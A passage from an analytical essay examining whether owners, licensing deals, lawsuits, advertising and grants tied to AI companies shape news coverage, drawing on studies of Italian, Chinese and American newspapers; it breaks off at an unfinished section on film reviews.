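Readers have already punished Bezos by canceling their subscriptions in large numbers. Fortune (2024) reported that at least 250,000 people, roughly a tenth of the Post's digital subscribers, canceled within days of the blocked endorsement in October 2024. Folkenflik puts the eventual number at more than 300,000, and counts another 75,000 who left after the changes to the opinion pages. Together, these cancellations equal about 15 percent of the 2.5 million subscriptions the paper had in October 2024.

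The lost revenue depends on what these readers had been paying. The Desk's *Washington Post joins Verizon’s subscription platform* (2023) gives a normal price of $12 a month or $120 a year. At the yearly price, the first group would have brought in $36 million a year and the second $9 million, a total of $45 million. At the monthly price, the total would be $54 million. Some paid much less, since Amazon Prime members had for years been able to subscribe for $3.99 a month, according to Nieman Lab. Mediaite's *More Than 60,000 Washington Post Customers Canceled Subscriptions* mentions a $40 yearly offer in 2026, which would put the loss at $15 million. None of these three estimates accounts for lost advertising, readers who came back, or readers who would have canceled anyway.

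$45 million is more than half of the $77 million the Post reportedly lost in 2023, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Lost More Than $100 Million in 2025*. Losing $45 million would affect Bezos, who has $250 billion, about as much as losing $180 would affect a person with $1 million. Amazon spent nearly as much, $40 million, to license a documentary about Melania Trump.

Bezos narrowed the opinion section a few months after the first wave of cancellations, and that set off a second wave. Readers did not make him reverse a decision he cared about. He may still have cared about the money. Mediaite, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that he set the job cuts in motion in late 2025, while the paper was still losing a lot of money. By September 2026 the Post expected to break even for the year, according to Tobitt's (2026) *Washington Post ‘on track to break even’ after four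 years of losses*.

Journalists bore much of the burden of that recovery. Readers who canceled their subscriptions to punish Bezos may have contributed to Fowler and the reporter who investigated Amazon losing their jobs. The cancellations can't be the whole explanation, since the paper's losses began in 2022 and Baron himself accepts that it had acute business problems. But pressure from readers restrains an owner less if the owner can respond by paying for less reporting.

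The episode is also a poor guide to how readers would respond to slanted AI coverage. Subscribers were reacting to a political decision that the Post had announced. They would have nothing to react to if an editor quietly dropped a story about a data center. Many who canceled could at least compare outlets, because they already subscribed to another one. YipitData's *67–70% of The Washington Post Cancelers Already Held Another National-News Subscription* (2026) analyzed email receipts from 770 people who canceled in late 2024 and 452 who did so in late 2025. Only 5 to 10 percent took out a new national-news subscription afterward. Competitors therefore gained few customers from the Post's troubles, and may have less to gain from exposing a rival's slant than the theory assumes.

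Those who think readers hold owners back can still argue that this protects news coverage. Owners have a recognized right to run the opinion pages, yet hundreds of thousands of Washington Post subscribers left when Bezos used it. An order to soften the reporting on Amazon would violate a much stronger norm and might drive away more. The Times found that Bezos stays out of the Post's daily operations, which fits this argument but would also fit an owner who had never wanted to interfere with the news.

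### Reporting that a rich owner pays for

Even an owner who causes some slant may leave the public better informed. Baron told PBS NewsHour in February 2026 that Bezos's early investment had let the Post almost double its staff, and that the paper was profitable for about six years in a row. Bezos later covered at least $277 million in losses between 2023 and 2025. Gentzkow and Shapiro accept that a public-spirited owner may supply more serious news than a company that only follows demand. If the alternative to Bezos was a much smaller regional paper, readers might reasonably accept a few missing Amazon stories in exchange for hundreds of investigations of other subjects.

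How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on how long the owner keeps funding the outlet, and Bezos has already cut back. The argument is also strongest for subjects far from the owner's business. Extra foreign correspondents don't make up for weak AI coverage if the reader needs to know about AI.

### A defense of company-owned media

TBPN has no long newsroom tradition to protect it, so its defenders base their case on its audience. *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* (Hunt, 2026), a commentary published in Fortune in April, argued that ownership is irrelevant if the owner is committed to editorial quality, invests in the outlet and employs people who know how to run it. On this view, OpenAI paid for the trust between the hosts and their audience, and would destroy that trust by turning the show into advertising. Jonathan Hunt has a business interest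 in this argument, because he is a vice president at HubSpot, a software company that owns The Hustle, My First Million and other media titles and uses them to find customers.

Hunt calls the conflict of interest "a valid concern". He also claims that audiences don't care who funds an outlet. This weakens his case, because audiences who don't care about ownership won't leave over it. He predicts that the winning technology companies will control how people understand their products. An owner with that goal has a reason to preserve an outlet's reputation, but may also want to use that reputation to shape how people see the company's products.

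TBPN's audience is largely founders, investors and operators, many of whom presumably share OpenAI's enthusiasm for AI. By Mullainathan and Shleifer's reasoning, they would be much less likely than the Post's subscribers to object to favorable coverage, and some would prefer it.

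## The case that other ties to AI companies matter more

Technology executives own only a handful of outlets, but a large part of the press has some financial tie to AI companies. *Platforms and Publishers* (2025), an online tracker, listed 100 confirmed AI deals between technology companies and publishers by February 2025, and estimated that 704 news brands shared in the licensing and revenue agreements. By October 2026 Google alone was paying more than 400 publications for content rights, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations firm's list. Other outlets are suing AI companies, and some accept grants from them. Someone can accept that Bezos influences the Post and still believe that these ties explain more of what the public reads about AI than ownership does.

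### Licensing deals

The Associated Press was the first major news organization to sign a licensing deal with OpenAI, in July 2023. Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media, Condé Nast and The Guardian had all followed by February 2025, and the Post signed that April. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with the publisher of the French newspaper Le Figaro. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also pay for news.

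Only about one in five of the deals on Everything-PR's list has a known price. The largest is News Corp's May 2024 contract with OpenAI, which The Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper, valued at more than $250 million over five years. The contract also covers the New York Post, The Times of London and many Australian papers, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, also reports a News Corp deal with Meta for up to $50 million a year, and one between OpenAI and India's Indian Express Group that may bring in $3 million a year.

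OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year, slightly more than the $45 million a year that canceled subscriptions may have cost the Post. OpenAI's payments, however, depend on a single customer.

The formula for an owner's chosen slant, s* = bk/r, shows why a contract might matter as much as a large shareholding. Suppose a publisher has a $250 million contract (k), and coverage as flattering as a press release would raise the chance of renewal by 8 percentage points (b). Then bk is $20 million, the same as for the owner with a $200 billion stake and a b of 0.01 percent. If r is $50 million for both, both choose a slant of 0.4. The contract is 800 times smaller than the stake, but coverage can affect it more because an AI company can read a publisher's coverage before deciding whether to renew, while one newspaper can barely move a share price.

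The 8 points are invented. If OpenAI cares only about the quality of the articles it gets, b is zero and the publisher gains nothing from slant. But these agreements do come up for renewal. Future, a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites, renewed its agreement in December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026). If publishers go easy on an AI company to keep its money, their coverage should be softest in the months before a contract runs out.

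Journalists at two outlets criticized their own employers' deals with AI companies in print. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes Damon Beres, then The Atlantic's technology editor, who called its agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain". At Vox, editorial director Bryan Walsh compared publishers trusting technology companies to Charlie Brown trusting Lucy to hold the football still. His piece was titled "This article is OpenAI training data", according to a summary on Slashdot. Days before announcing its deal, The Atlantic also ran an essay in which Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology site The Information, accused publishers of "absolving AI companies of theft".

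Writers at both outlets were clearly willing to criticize the deals. But the announcements were big news, and both outlets would have looked foolish if nobody on staff had objected. The writers were also defending their profession's copyrights. A reporter's decision two years later about whether to spend a month investigating ChatGPT is much less public.

No published study appears to have tested whether an outlet's coverage of an AI company changed after a licensing deal. The closest evidence concerns access to websites. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that, because of their licensing deals, The Atlantic and Vox Media stopped telling OpenAI's crawler to stay away from their sites. That was the business side carrying out a contract, and the newsrooms' coverage may not have changed.

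Most of these contracts pay the publisher rather than the newsroom, so reporters gain only indirectly. Le Monde, an exception, shares 25 percent of its AI revenue with its journalists, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). This gives each of them a small personal stake in the AI companies that pay the paper.

### OpenAI's money at Axios

Axios, an American news company owned by Cox Enterprises, has closer ties to an AI company than most outlets do. Under a three-year agreement, OpenAI pays the start-up costs of 13 local newsletters and gives the staff free use of its tools. In return, OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) describes how Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, won over Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who now also oversees TBPN. VandeHei said of OpenAI that "they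 need some wins."

VandeHei told the Review that the contract is "silent" on a firewall between OpenAI and the newsroom because both sides took Axios's independence for granted. Neither company would reveal the amount, or whether Axios had given up its right to sue. Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its stories about OpenAI, unless they concern media deals.

Axios has repeatedly covered allegations that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides, and its local reporters in cities where OpenAI helped pay for the newsletters have written about fights over data centers. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's money has not stopped Axios from publishing bad news about AI, though it doesn't rule out a softer tone. Any softening would be hard to attribute to the money, since VandeHei was already hoping to automate some routine tasks in local news before ChatGPT came out.

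VandeHei leaves it to readers to judge whether Axios favors its sponsors. "The market will set the relationship," he said. Readers can hardly judge this if most of Axios's stories about OpenAI don't mention the deal.

### Lawsuits

A publisher that sues an AI company has the opposite stake. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and reportedly wants billions of dollars in damages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, counts 10.8 million works that publishers in the litigation say they own. As of early November 2026, the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment, which could settle the central questions without a trial. More than 30 American local publishers, with about 400 titles, have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. USA Today Co. is asking OpenAI for $250 million, about what News Corp agreed to accept from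 OpenAI over five years.

A claim of that size is an owner's stake, even though the owner isn't a technology executive. The Times' publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, has complained that the press was "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about "abuses by AI companies", according to Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*. A Times reporter who covers OpenAI therefore knows the publisher's view of the company, much as a Post reporter knows that the paper's owner founded Amazon.

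Harsh coverage probably does little to help a publisher win in court, because a judge will decide the copyright questions on legal arguments. It could matter more in politics. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google have lobbied the Trump administration for a right to train their models on publicly available material. Publishers who oppose this have a reason to make the public angry about it.

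Several large publishers are taking money from some AI companies while suing others, as Everything-PR's list shows.

| Publisher | Has deals with | Reported payments | Is suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta, Apple | More than $250 million over five years from OpenAI; up to $50 million a year from Meta | Perplexity, Brave |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
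| USA Today Co. | Perplexity, Microsoft, Meta | Not public | OpenAI |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Not public | Perplexity |

Perplexity runs an AI search engine, and Brave makes a web browser. If news outlets' ties to AI companies shape their coverage, the Times should be hard on OpenAI and gentler on Amazon, and The Wall Street Journal should be gentler on OpenAI than the Times is.

The lawsuits also make the Times a poor benchmark for the Post. If the Times covers OpenAI more harshly, comparing the two papers can't show whether Bezos softened the Post's coverage or the lawsuit made the Times's harsher. An outlet's interest can also reverse abruptly. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025, then settled in May 2026 by becoming its paid partner.

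### Advertising and the car-recall study

The best evidence that outside money can change an outlet's news coverage comes from the car industry. Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen studied how American newspapers covered safety recalls, and Carnegie Mellon University summarized their research in *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more* (2020). The economists took every recall by the nine largest carmakers in the US market between 2000 and 2014 and found more than 13,600 articles about recalls in 115 daily newspapers. They then matched the coverage with monthly figures on what manufacturers and local dealers spent on advertising in each paper.

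Recalls suit this kind of study because carmakers that advertise would like them to go unnoticed, while readers who own the cars want to know about them. Beattie and his colleagues estimated how much local readers would care from survey data on which brands people drove in each area. If a paper ran less about a big advertiser's recalls despite that interest, it was unlikely to be giving readers what they wanted.

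When a manufacturer had bought more advertising over the previous two years, newspapers were less likely to cover its vehicle recalls, and those that did ran fewer articles. The effect was larger for recalls that involved many vehicles or more dangerous defects, which readers most needed to know about. It was strongest at small newspapers that carried local dealers' ads. The university's summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so it doesn't establish whether advertising influences coverage more than an owner does.

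The study also found that the favoritism was weaker where newspapers competed, which supports the view that competition protects readers. When Craigslist, the classified-ads website, entered a newspaper's market and took away revenue, the paper became more dependent on its remaining advertisers and protected them more.

AI may now be hurting publishers as Craigslist did. The Tow Center cites an estimate from early 2025 that AI search bots sent publishers 95.7 percent less click-through traffic than ordinary Google search did. A publisher that loses readers to chatbots needs the chatbot makers' money more. It is unclear, though, whether any newspaper depends on an AI company's advertising as much as newspapers depended on carmakers' advertising. According to the university, advertising supplied nearly 80 percent of American newspapers' revenue, and carmakers were among the biggest buyers.

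### Access and company sources

Reporters also need things that AI companies don't sell, such as interviews with executives, early use of a new model, or a reply before a deadline. A company can give its next exclusive to a competing outlet that is friendlier. Reporters depend on the company most for subjects they can't examine themselves, such as a model still in testing. Fowler, by contrast, could buy an Alexa speaker and criticize it without Amazon's help.

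Axios's exclusive *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) shows how a story can rest on company sources. It quotes an OpenAI executive, who said the company's news partnerships had shown "great success", and the head of the nonprofit receiving the money, but no critics. It does mention newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI, and it discloses Axios's own deal with the company at the end. The reporter may simply have thought that a renewed grant didn't call for an opposing voice, so this example doesn't prove favoritism.

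Some evidence also suggests that an outlet can fight an AI company and keep its access. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, mentions a combative onstage interview that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to the hosts of a New York Times podcast in 2025. By then, the Times had been suing OpenAI for more than a year. Altman may put up with the lawsuit because he wants to reach Times readers, in which case a small trade publication could not count on the same treatment.

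### Grants from OpenAI

OpenAI has become the largest corporate donor to American journalism. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) puts its cash gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, far more than Google's or Microsoft's. Much of the money passes through two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits for OpenAI products. In September it promised Lenfest $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

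These grants mostly help newsrooms use AI for tasks such as translation, data analysis and fundraising, and they don't pay for stories about OpenAI. The nonprofits also act as intermediaries between the company and the newsrooms. OpenAI's Tom Rubin told Axios that the partnerships were part of the company's mission, not a commercial necessity. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks that OpenAI treats the money as marketing and that the company hopes it will discourage regulation and taxes.

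Tofel would still take the money. He has seen editors stand up to donors many times, though he thinks larger sums make it more tempting to give in. He wants outlets to tell readers when OpenAI paid for a tool, even if the money came through a nonprofit, and to spend correspondingly more on investigating AI companies. He discloses that both nonprofits are occasional consulting clients of his.

### Grants from people worried about AI risk

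The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, directly pays for reporting about AI. It has placed early-career journalists at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, the foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would also begin giving grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

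OpenAI has tried to use these donors against an unwelcome story. In fall 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained privately that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors, appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, but the donor's identity didn't affect whether OpenAI had made the threats. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused the company of attacking the reporter instead of answering the findings.

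Tarbell says that it never directs assignments or angles and that host newsrooms have complete control over fellows' work. It also says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an otherwise skeptical article, repeats that claim. People at several host outlets confirmed to Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Some of the fellows' stories have been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic.

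A firewall of this kind can stop a donor from changing a story, but the donor has already decided that there will be more stories about AI. If the money pays for a reporter who would otherwise have covered banks, AI companies get more scrutiny even if the donor never interferes with the reporting. This influences what readers see, though many of them would welcome it. Tarbell influences coverage more directly in this way than OpenAI does, because OpenAI's grants mostly pay for tools.

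These ties overlap so much that it is difficult to find an uninvolved outlet. The Washington Examiner signed a licensing deal with Meta in December 2025, around the time it criticized Tarbell. Time has had four Tarbell fellows, and its owner's company holds a stake in Anthropic. When Tani asked an expert on nonprofit media ethics about the fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations.

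### How these ties compare with ownership

| Tie | Power to dismiss the editor | How the outlet can get out | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology owner | Yes | It can't, unless the owner sells | Usually the owner's name and main companies |
| Licensing deal | No | Let the contract expire | The announcement, but rarely the price |
| Lawsuit | No | Settle or withdraw | Court filings |
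| Advertising | No | Turn down the ads | The ads, but not the total spending |
| Access to the company | No | Report without its help | Very little |
| Grant | No | Decline the next one | Only what the outlet discloses |

The strongest argument for worrying about ownership first is an owner's power over the editor. Bezos and the Ellisons have both used that power to install editors of their choice. OpenAI could only complain to NBC, and the only known result was a disclosure. But an AI company may not need the power to dismiss an editor if the publisher has it and badly wants to renew its contract with the company. Payments from AI companies should therefore matter most at outlets that are short of money. A rich owner could protect a newsroom from their influence, since Bezos can do without a few million dollars from OpenAI far more easily than a struggling local paper can.

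Most of the other ties are also easier for an outlet to end. The Times refused OpenAI's terms and sued, and it now sells its articles to Amazon. For a poorer outlet, the greater danger is that the company will end the deal first. Google in 2020 and Facebook in 2021 each promised $1 billion for news over three years, but the Tow Center reports that both had cut back sharply by 2023. An outlet that expects this to happen again may be less eager to please the company, or it may try harder to keep the money coming as long as possible.

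Journalists under pressure from an owner can look for another employer, but that is harder where a few owners control most of the news. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared 55 countries and found that journalists reported more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated, with a correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between concentration and pressure from business managers was slightly higher, at 0.37. Commercial pressure and pressure from owners thus seem to rise together, and a comparison of countries can't show which affects coverage more.

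Ownership is the easiest of these ties for readers to see. Most people who follow the news know that Bezos founded Amazon, but an Axios reader may not know that OpenAI pays for the local newsletter. Critics can therefore find conflicts of interest much more easily at the Post than at Axios, and may overestimate how much of the problem is due to ownership.

The effect of widespread deals would also be hard to detect by comparing outlets. If nearly all of them take money from OpenAI and cover it a little less critically, none will stand out. The Post would look normal even if its coverage, like everyone else's, had become too friendly. A researcher would have to look for a change in each outlet's coverage around the date it signed its deal.

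## Do outlets go easier on their owners' companies?

An outlet should be kinder to its owner's companies than comparable outlets are if the owner's business interests shape coverage, but not if editors and readers hold the owner back. Researchers have tested this with articles about Italian and Chinese companies, reports on an American telecommunications law, and reviews of Hollywood films. Most of the studies found favoritism, but the largest, on film reviews, did not. None of this research concerns AI companies.

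### Separating an owner's influence from other causes

On May 18, 2010, the Italian carmaker Fiat announced that its monthly sales had fallen by 26.6 percent. La Repubblica put the drop in its headline. La Stampa, which belonged to Fiat, led with "Fiat's sales surge in UK and Spain". In *Ownership Ties, Conflict of Interest, and the Tone of News*, Bajo, Bigelli and Raimondo (2020) give these headlines as an example of the favorable coverage they suspected Italian newspapers of regularly giving their owners, though one pair of headlines can't establish a pattern.

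Averages over many articles can mislead too. If La Stampa wrote more gently about Fiat than La Repubblica did about other companies, La Stampa might simply be a mild paper, or Fiat might have had better news to report. Bajo and his colleagues removed such causes with a regression, a statistical method that here splits the tone of each article into parts:

tone = newspaper effect + company effect + year effect + b × tie + remainder.

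The newspaper effect measures how harshly a paper writes about companies in general. The company effect measures how harshly all the papers write about one company, and the year effect accounts for recessions and booms. The tie equals 1 if the newspaper and the company have an ownership link, and 0 otherwise. So b is the change in tone when a paper covers a company it is linked to, after adjusting for the newspaper, company and year effects.

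This regression can't account for a paper's specific relationship with one company. La Stampa is based in Turin, Fiat's home city, and its readers may have wanted gentle coverage of a big local employer regardless of who owned the paper. A change of owner helps with this problem because the city and most of the readers stay the same. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in coverage at the affected outlet with the change over the same period at an unaffected one.

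Suppose the owner of a software company buys a newspaper called the Courier, while the rival Gazette keeps its old owner. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (hostile) to 100 (glowing).

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier on the software company | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Gazette on the software company | 46 | 51 | +5 |
| Courier on other companies | 48 | 50 | +2 |
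| Gazette on other companies | 45 | 46 | +1 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the new owner for all 8 points. But the Gazette also warmed to the company by 5 points, perhaps because the company released a good product, and that leaves 3. The Courier also became slightly kinder to other companies than the Gazette did, as it might under an editor who liked business. Subtracting that difference as well leaves 2 points that are specific to the owner's company:

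(8 − 5) − (2 − 1) = 2.

The answer depends on the assumption that the two papers' coverage would have changed in the same way if nobody had bought the Courier. Researchers can check whether it did before the purchase, but not whether it would have afterward, when the Gazette's coverage might have changed for another reason, such as a copyright lawsuit it filed against the software company.

### Italian newspapers and their shareholders

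Bajo and his colleagues analyzed about 123,000 articles on companies on the Milan stock exchange that five of Italy's best-selling newspapers published between 2007 and 2011. Thirty-seven of the companies had a tie to at least one of the papers. In most of these ties, the company or the group it belonged to controlled the publisher or held at least 5 percent of its votes. The researchers translated a list of negative words that finance scholars use for English texts into Italian and counted how often the words appeared.

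Negative words made up 2.24 percent of the average article. When a newspaper wrote about a company it had a tie with, the share was 0.28 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 12 percent. In an average article of 340 words, that is about one fewer negative word. The newspapers seem to have softened bad news about these companies, but they did not use significantly more positive words.

Coverage was softer when the company owned a larger stake in the newspaper. Companies that owned more than 20 percent of the publisher got about 0.42 points fewer negative words, compared with 0.16 points for companies with smaller stakes. The model of the owner's choice would predict this if bigger shareholders have more influence over the paper.

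Bajo and his colleagues also concluded that papers with better reputations slanted less, but the evidence for that is weaker, and much of it comes from one unusual paper, Il Giornale. They rated reputation by political neutrality, how often British and American papers cited each title, and common perception. Il Giornale, a strongly right-wing paper with a low rating, used 0.74 points fewer negative words about companies it had ties with. At the three reputable papers, Corriere della Sera, La Repubblica and La Stampa, the reduction was between 0.18 and 0.26 points. But Il Resto del Carlino, which also had a low rating, showed no softening in the main test, though it did show some when the researchers took the size of each stake into account.

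A newspaper also ran about twice as many articles about a company it had a tie with as the other papers ran about that company. The extra coverage could be free publicity, but it could also be that local readers want more news about local employers, as in Turin.

The ownership ties hardly changed over the five years, so Bajo and his colleagues could not compare a paper's coverage before and after a tie began. Companies with ties may also have bought more advertising in those papers. More than half the articles about companies with ties came from Corriere della Sera, which a group of shareholders controlled jointly, so the study provides less evidence about papers with a single owner than the total number of articles suggests. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish owners' pressure from journalists' self-censorship.

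### Chinese newspapers before and after an investment

*Common Business Group Affiliation and Media Bias* (Ru, Xie and Xue, 2020) examines what happens when a business group buys into both a newspaper and other companies. Jeff Bezos's purchase of The Washington Post and Alibaba's of the South China Morning Post prompted the study. Ru, Xie and Xue chose China because such groups are common there and many had invested in struggling papers. Outside investors could buy shares only in the businesses that printed a Chinese newspaper, distributed it and sold its advertising, not in the part that employed its editors.

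Ru and his co-authors identified 19 business groups that had invested in 13 newspaper groups and held shares in 474 listed companies. They compared each newspaper's coverage of a company it was linked to with coverage in papers of the same type in the same city that had no link to that company. The sample included 117,784 articles from 2005 to 2016. Software classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. On a scale from about −1 to 1, the average article scored 0.33. Articles in papers that shared an investor with the company scored about 0.05 higher, or 14.4 percent more positive.

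This study deals with the Turin problem much better than the Italian one does. Using difference-in-differences, Ru and colleagues found no significant gap in tone until the year after the shared investment began, and the gap then lasted. Tone still became more positive when they compared each newspaper's coverage of a company with its own earlier coverage of that company.

The result held when Ru and colleagues looked only at cases in which the group had owned the company's shares before it invested in the newspaper. It also held in a stricter version that required the group's stake in the company to stay almost constant afterward. These restrictions guard against another explanation for the timing, that the group bought shares because it knew good news was coming and the newspaper then reported that news.

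Newspapers' articles about companies that shared their investor matched the companies' stock returns less closely than other papers' articles did, which suggests that the coverage wasn't more positive because the investor gave the newspapers better access. When a company announced disappointing earnings, newspapers that shared its investor covered them more favorably than other papers did, but after good earnings there was no significant difference. The newspapers published more positive stories about these companies, though not fewer negative ones. As in Italy, much of the slant was in how papers presented bad news.

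Tone increased more when the group had a larger stake in the company. The increase was 0.077 when the holding was worth more than the median, and 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero, when it was worth less. The slant was also stronger where the group owned more of the newspaper's business arm, and where the company was performing badly or deeply in debt.

The pressure could be direct. Tomorrow Group, an investor, gave a financial newspaper a list of companies to cover favorably. The head of another newspaper group told an editor to stop publishing negative news about the State Grid Corporation, which planned to invest in the group's financial news website.

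All Chinese newspapers belong to the state, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the United States. The investors also had no formal power over editors, so they resemble a company whose money a struggling outlet can't afford to lose more than they resemble Bezos. The slant was strongest at papers without government funding. These findings also support the view that financial dependence can matter as much as ownership.

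### Favorable coverage from papers the company doesn't own

All these comparisons treat newspapers without a tie to the company as neutral. Yu, Guo and Faff (2025), in *The Spillover Effect of Media Ownership on Mainstream Media Discourse*, give a reason to doubt this. They studied how China's eight leading financial newspapers covered Chinese listed companies that owned stakes in media businesses. None of the companies owned any of the eight papers, but the papers gave them more coverage than other companies, and more favorable coverage.

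Yu and colleagues think owning a media business brings a company into a network of publishers, printers and advertising agencies that do each other favors. The effect was stronger when the company's media business was in the same city as one of the newspapers, and when the company was going through a scandal. It weakened after a scandal at one of the eight papers, the 21st Century Business Herald. Companies that invest in media may differ from others in ways that also earn them good press. To try to rule this out, Yu and colleagues used several matching methods and two outside events.

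If newspapers with no tie to the owner also favor the owner's company, comparing coverage with theirs will understate the owner's influence. In the invented example, the Gazette's 5 points might include some goodwill toward a fellow newspaper owner. Yu and colleagues chose China partly because they expected personal connections to matter more there, so this problem is probably smaller in the United States. It could still arise if American outlets avoided offending a technology company that might later buy them or do business with them.

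### The Wall Street Journal after 2007

News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's media company, completed its purchase of Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in December 2007. Dow Jones's previous owners, the Bancroft family, had no other business under the company's name to protect, while News Corp had a film studio, cable channels and satellite television. *Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage* (Kedia and Kim, 2024) compared the Journal's tone before and after the purchase with that of The New York Times. The Journal became significantly more negative than the Times toward News Corp's competitors. The Journal's reporting also affected share prices, so the change could have cost those competitors money.

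This is slant against an owner's rivals, which a study of the owner's own companies would miss. It is also the best American evidence here on ordinary business news. But the Journal changed in many other ways after the purchase. According to the Pew Research Center, coverage of the media took up 2 percent of the space on the Journal's front page in 2007 and then almost disappeared, while lifestyle coverage doubled by 2010. If editors dropped routine stories about media companies but kept reports of trouble, the tone toward News Corp's rivals would have worsened even if no one intended to hurt them. The Times also competed with the Journal for readers, so it was not a perfectly neutral comparison.

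In *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust*, Luo, Manconi and Massa (2026) studied the same purchase, looking for political slant in Dow Jones Newswires, the financial news service that News Corp acquired with the Journal. They found no change in how the service covered companies aligned with Republicans or Democrats, but after the purchase investors gave less weight to its favorable news about Republican-aligned companies.

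Minority shareholders may benefit too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Media in Hedge Fund Activism*, studied hedge funds that buy into companies and campaign to change how they are run. Before a campaign, coverage of the target company was more negative if the fund owned more News Corp shares, and less negative if the company spent more on advertising in Dow Jones outlets. Negative coverage helped the funds win. If this holds elsewhere, Elon Musk's investment in Skydance could affect CNN or CBS News even though he has no votes at the company.

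### The 1996 Telecommunications Act

Congress rewrote American telecommunications law in 1996, greatly benefiting companies that owned television stations. The new law let them own more stations and gave existing broadcasters free use of new airwaves for digital television. The government could otherwise have auctioned those airwaves, which the FCC valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. Newspaper coverage of the 1996 law is the closest parallel to coverage of AI legislation, because newspaper owners were lobbying over technical legislation that most readers knew little about.

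*Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* (Snider and Page, 1997) examined what newspapers published about the airwaves in the first four months of 1996. Among papers that ran editorials on the subject, every one whose owner got more than 20 percent of its revenue from television supported giving broadcasters free use of the airwaves, and all the others opposed it. The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant for opinion articles by outside writers.

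The perfect split is less impressive than it looks. Snider and Page disclose in a footnote that they also considered a cutoff of 10 percent, and that 20 percent "neatly divided the editorials". At 10 percent, the result is weaker for editorials and stronger for outside writers. The papers below the 20 percent cutoff also included The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, which might have opposed the handout because they were national papers under close scrutiny. The results for editorials also don't show that television money influenced reporters.

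*Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared how a law loosening limits on television station ownership was covered in newspapers whose owners stood to gain from it and in newspapers whose owners did not. According to Salt Lake Community College's textbook *The Contemporary News Media Ecosystem*, 15 percent of the stories in papers whose owners stood to gain mentioned any negative consequence of the law, compared with 58 percent in papers whose owners had no television business.

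That gap of 43 percentage points is much larger than the effect in Italy, which was one negative word per article. It is also a more serious kind of slant, because readers can't weigh an objection they never learn about. However, Gilens and Hertzman compared different newspapers covering the same law, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the papers. For example, papers with television owners might have been less critical of deregulation in general. Their coverage of a similar law that did not affect television would help settle this, as the last two rows of the invented example do for companies.

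The television networks had an even larger stake and barely covered the airwaves. From mid-1994 until Congress passed the law in February 1996, Snider and Page could find no national network report on whether the government should give the airwaves away or sell them. The networks replied that the subject was not newsworthy. Yet Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader and a leading presidential candidate, had held up the law for more than a month over this question, and the Times, the Journal and the Post covered the dispute extensively. Between about 1990 and mid-1994, when the same networks could present high-definition television as a contest between America and Japan, they had mentioned it in at least 37 stories.

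CNN, a cable channel that did not need the airwaves, stood out for airing criticism of the handout. The contrast makes the networks' silence look more suspicious, but CNN wasn't neutral either, because its parent company was one of the country's largest cable companies and competed with the broadcasters.

### Reviews of the owner's films

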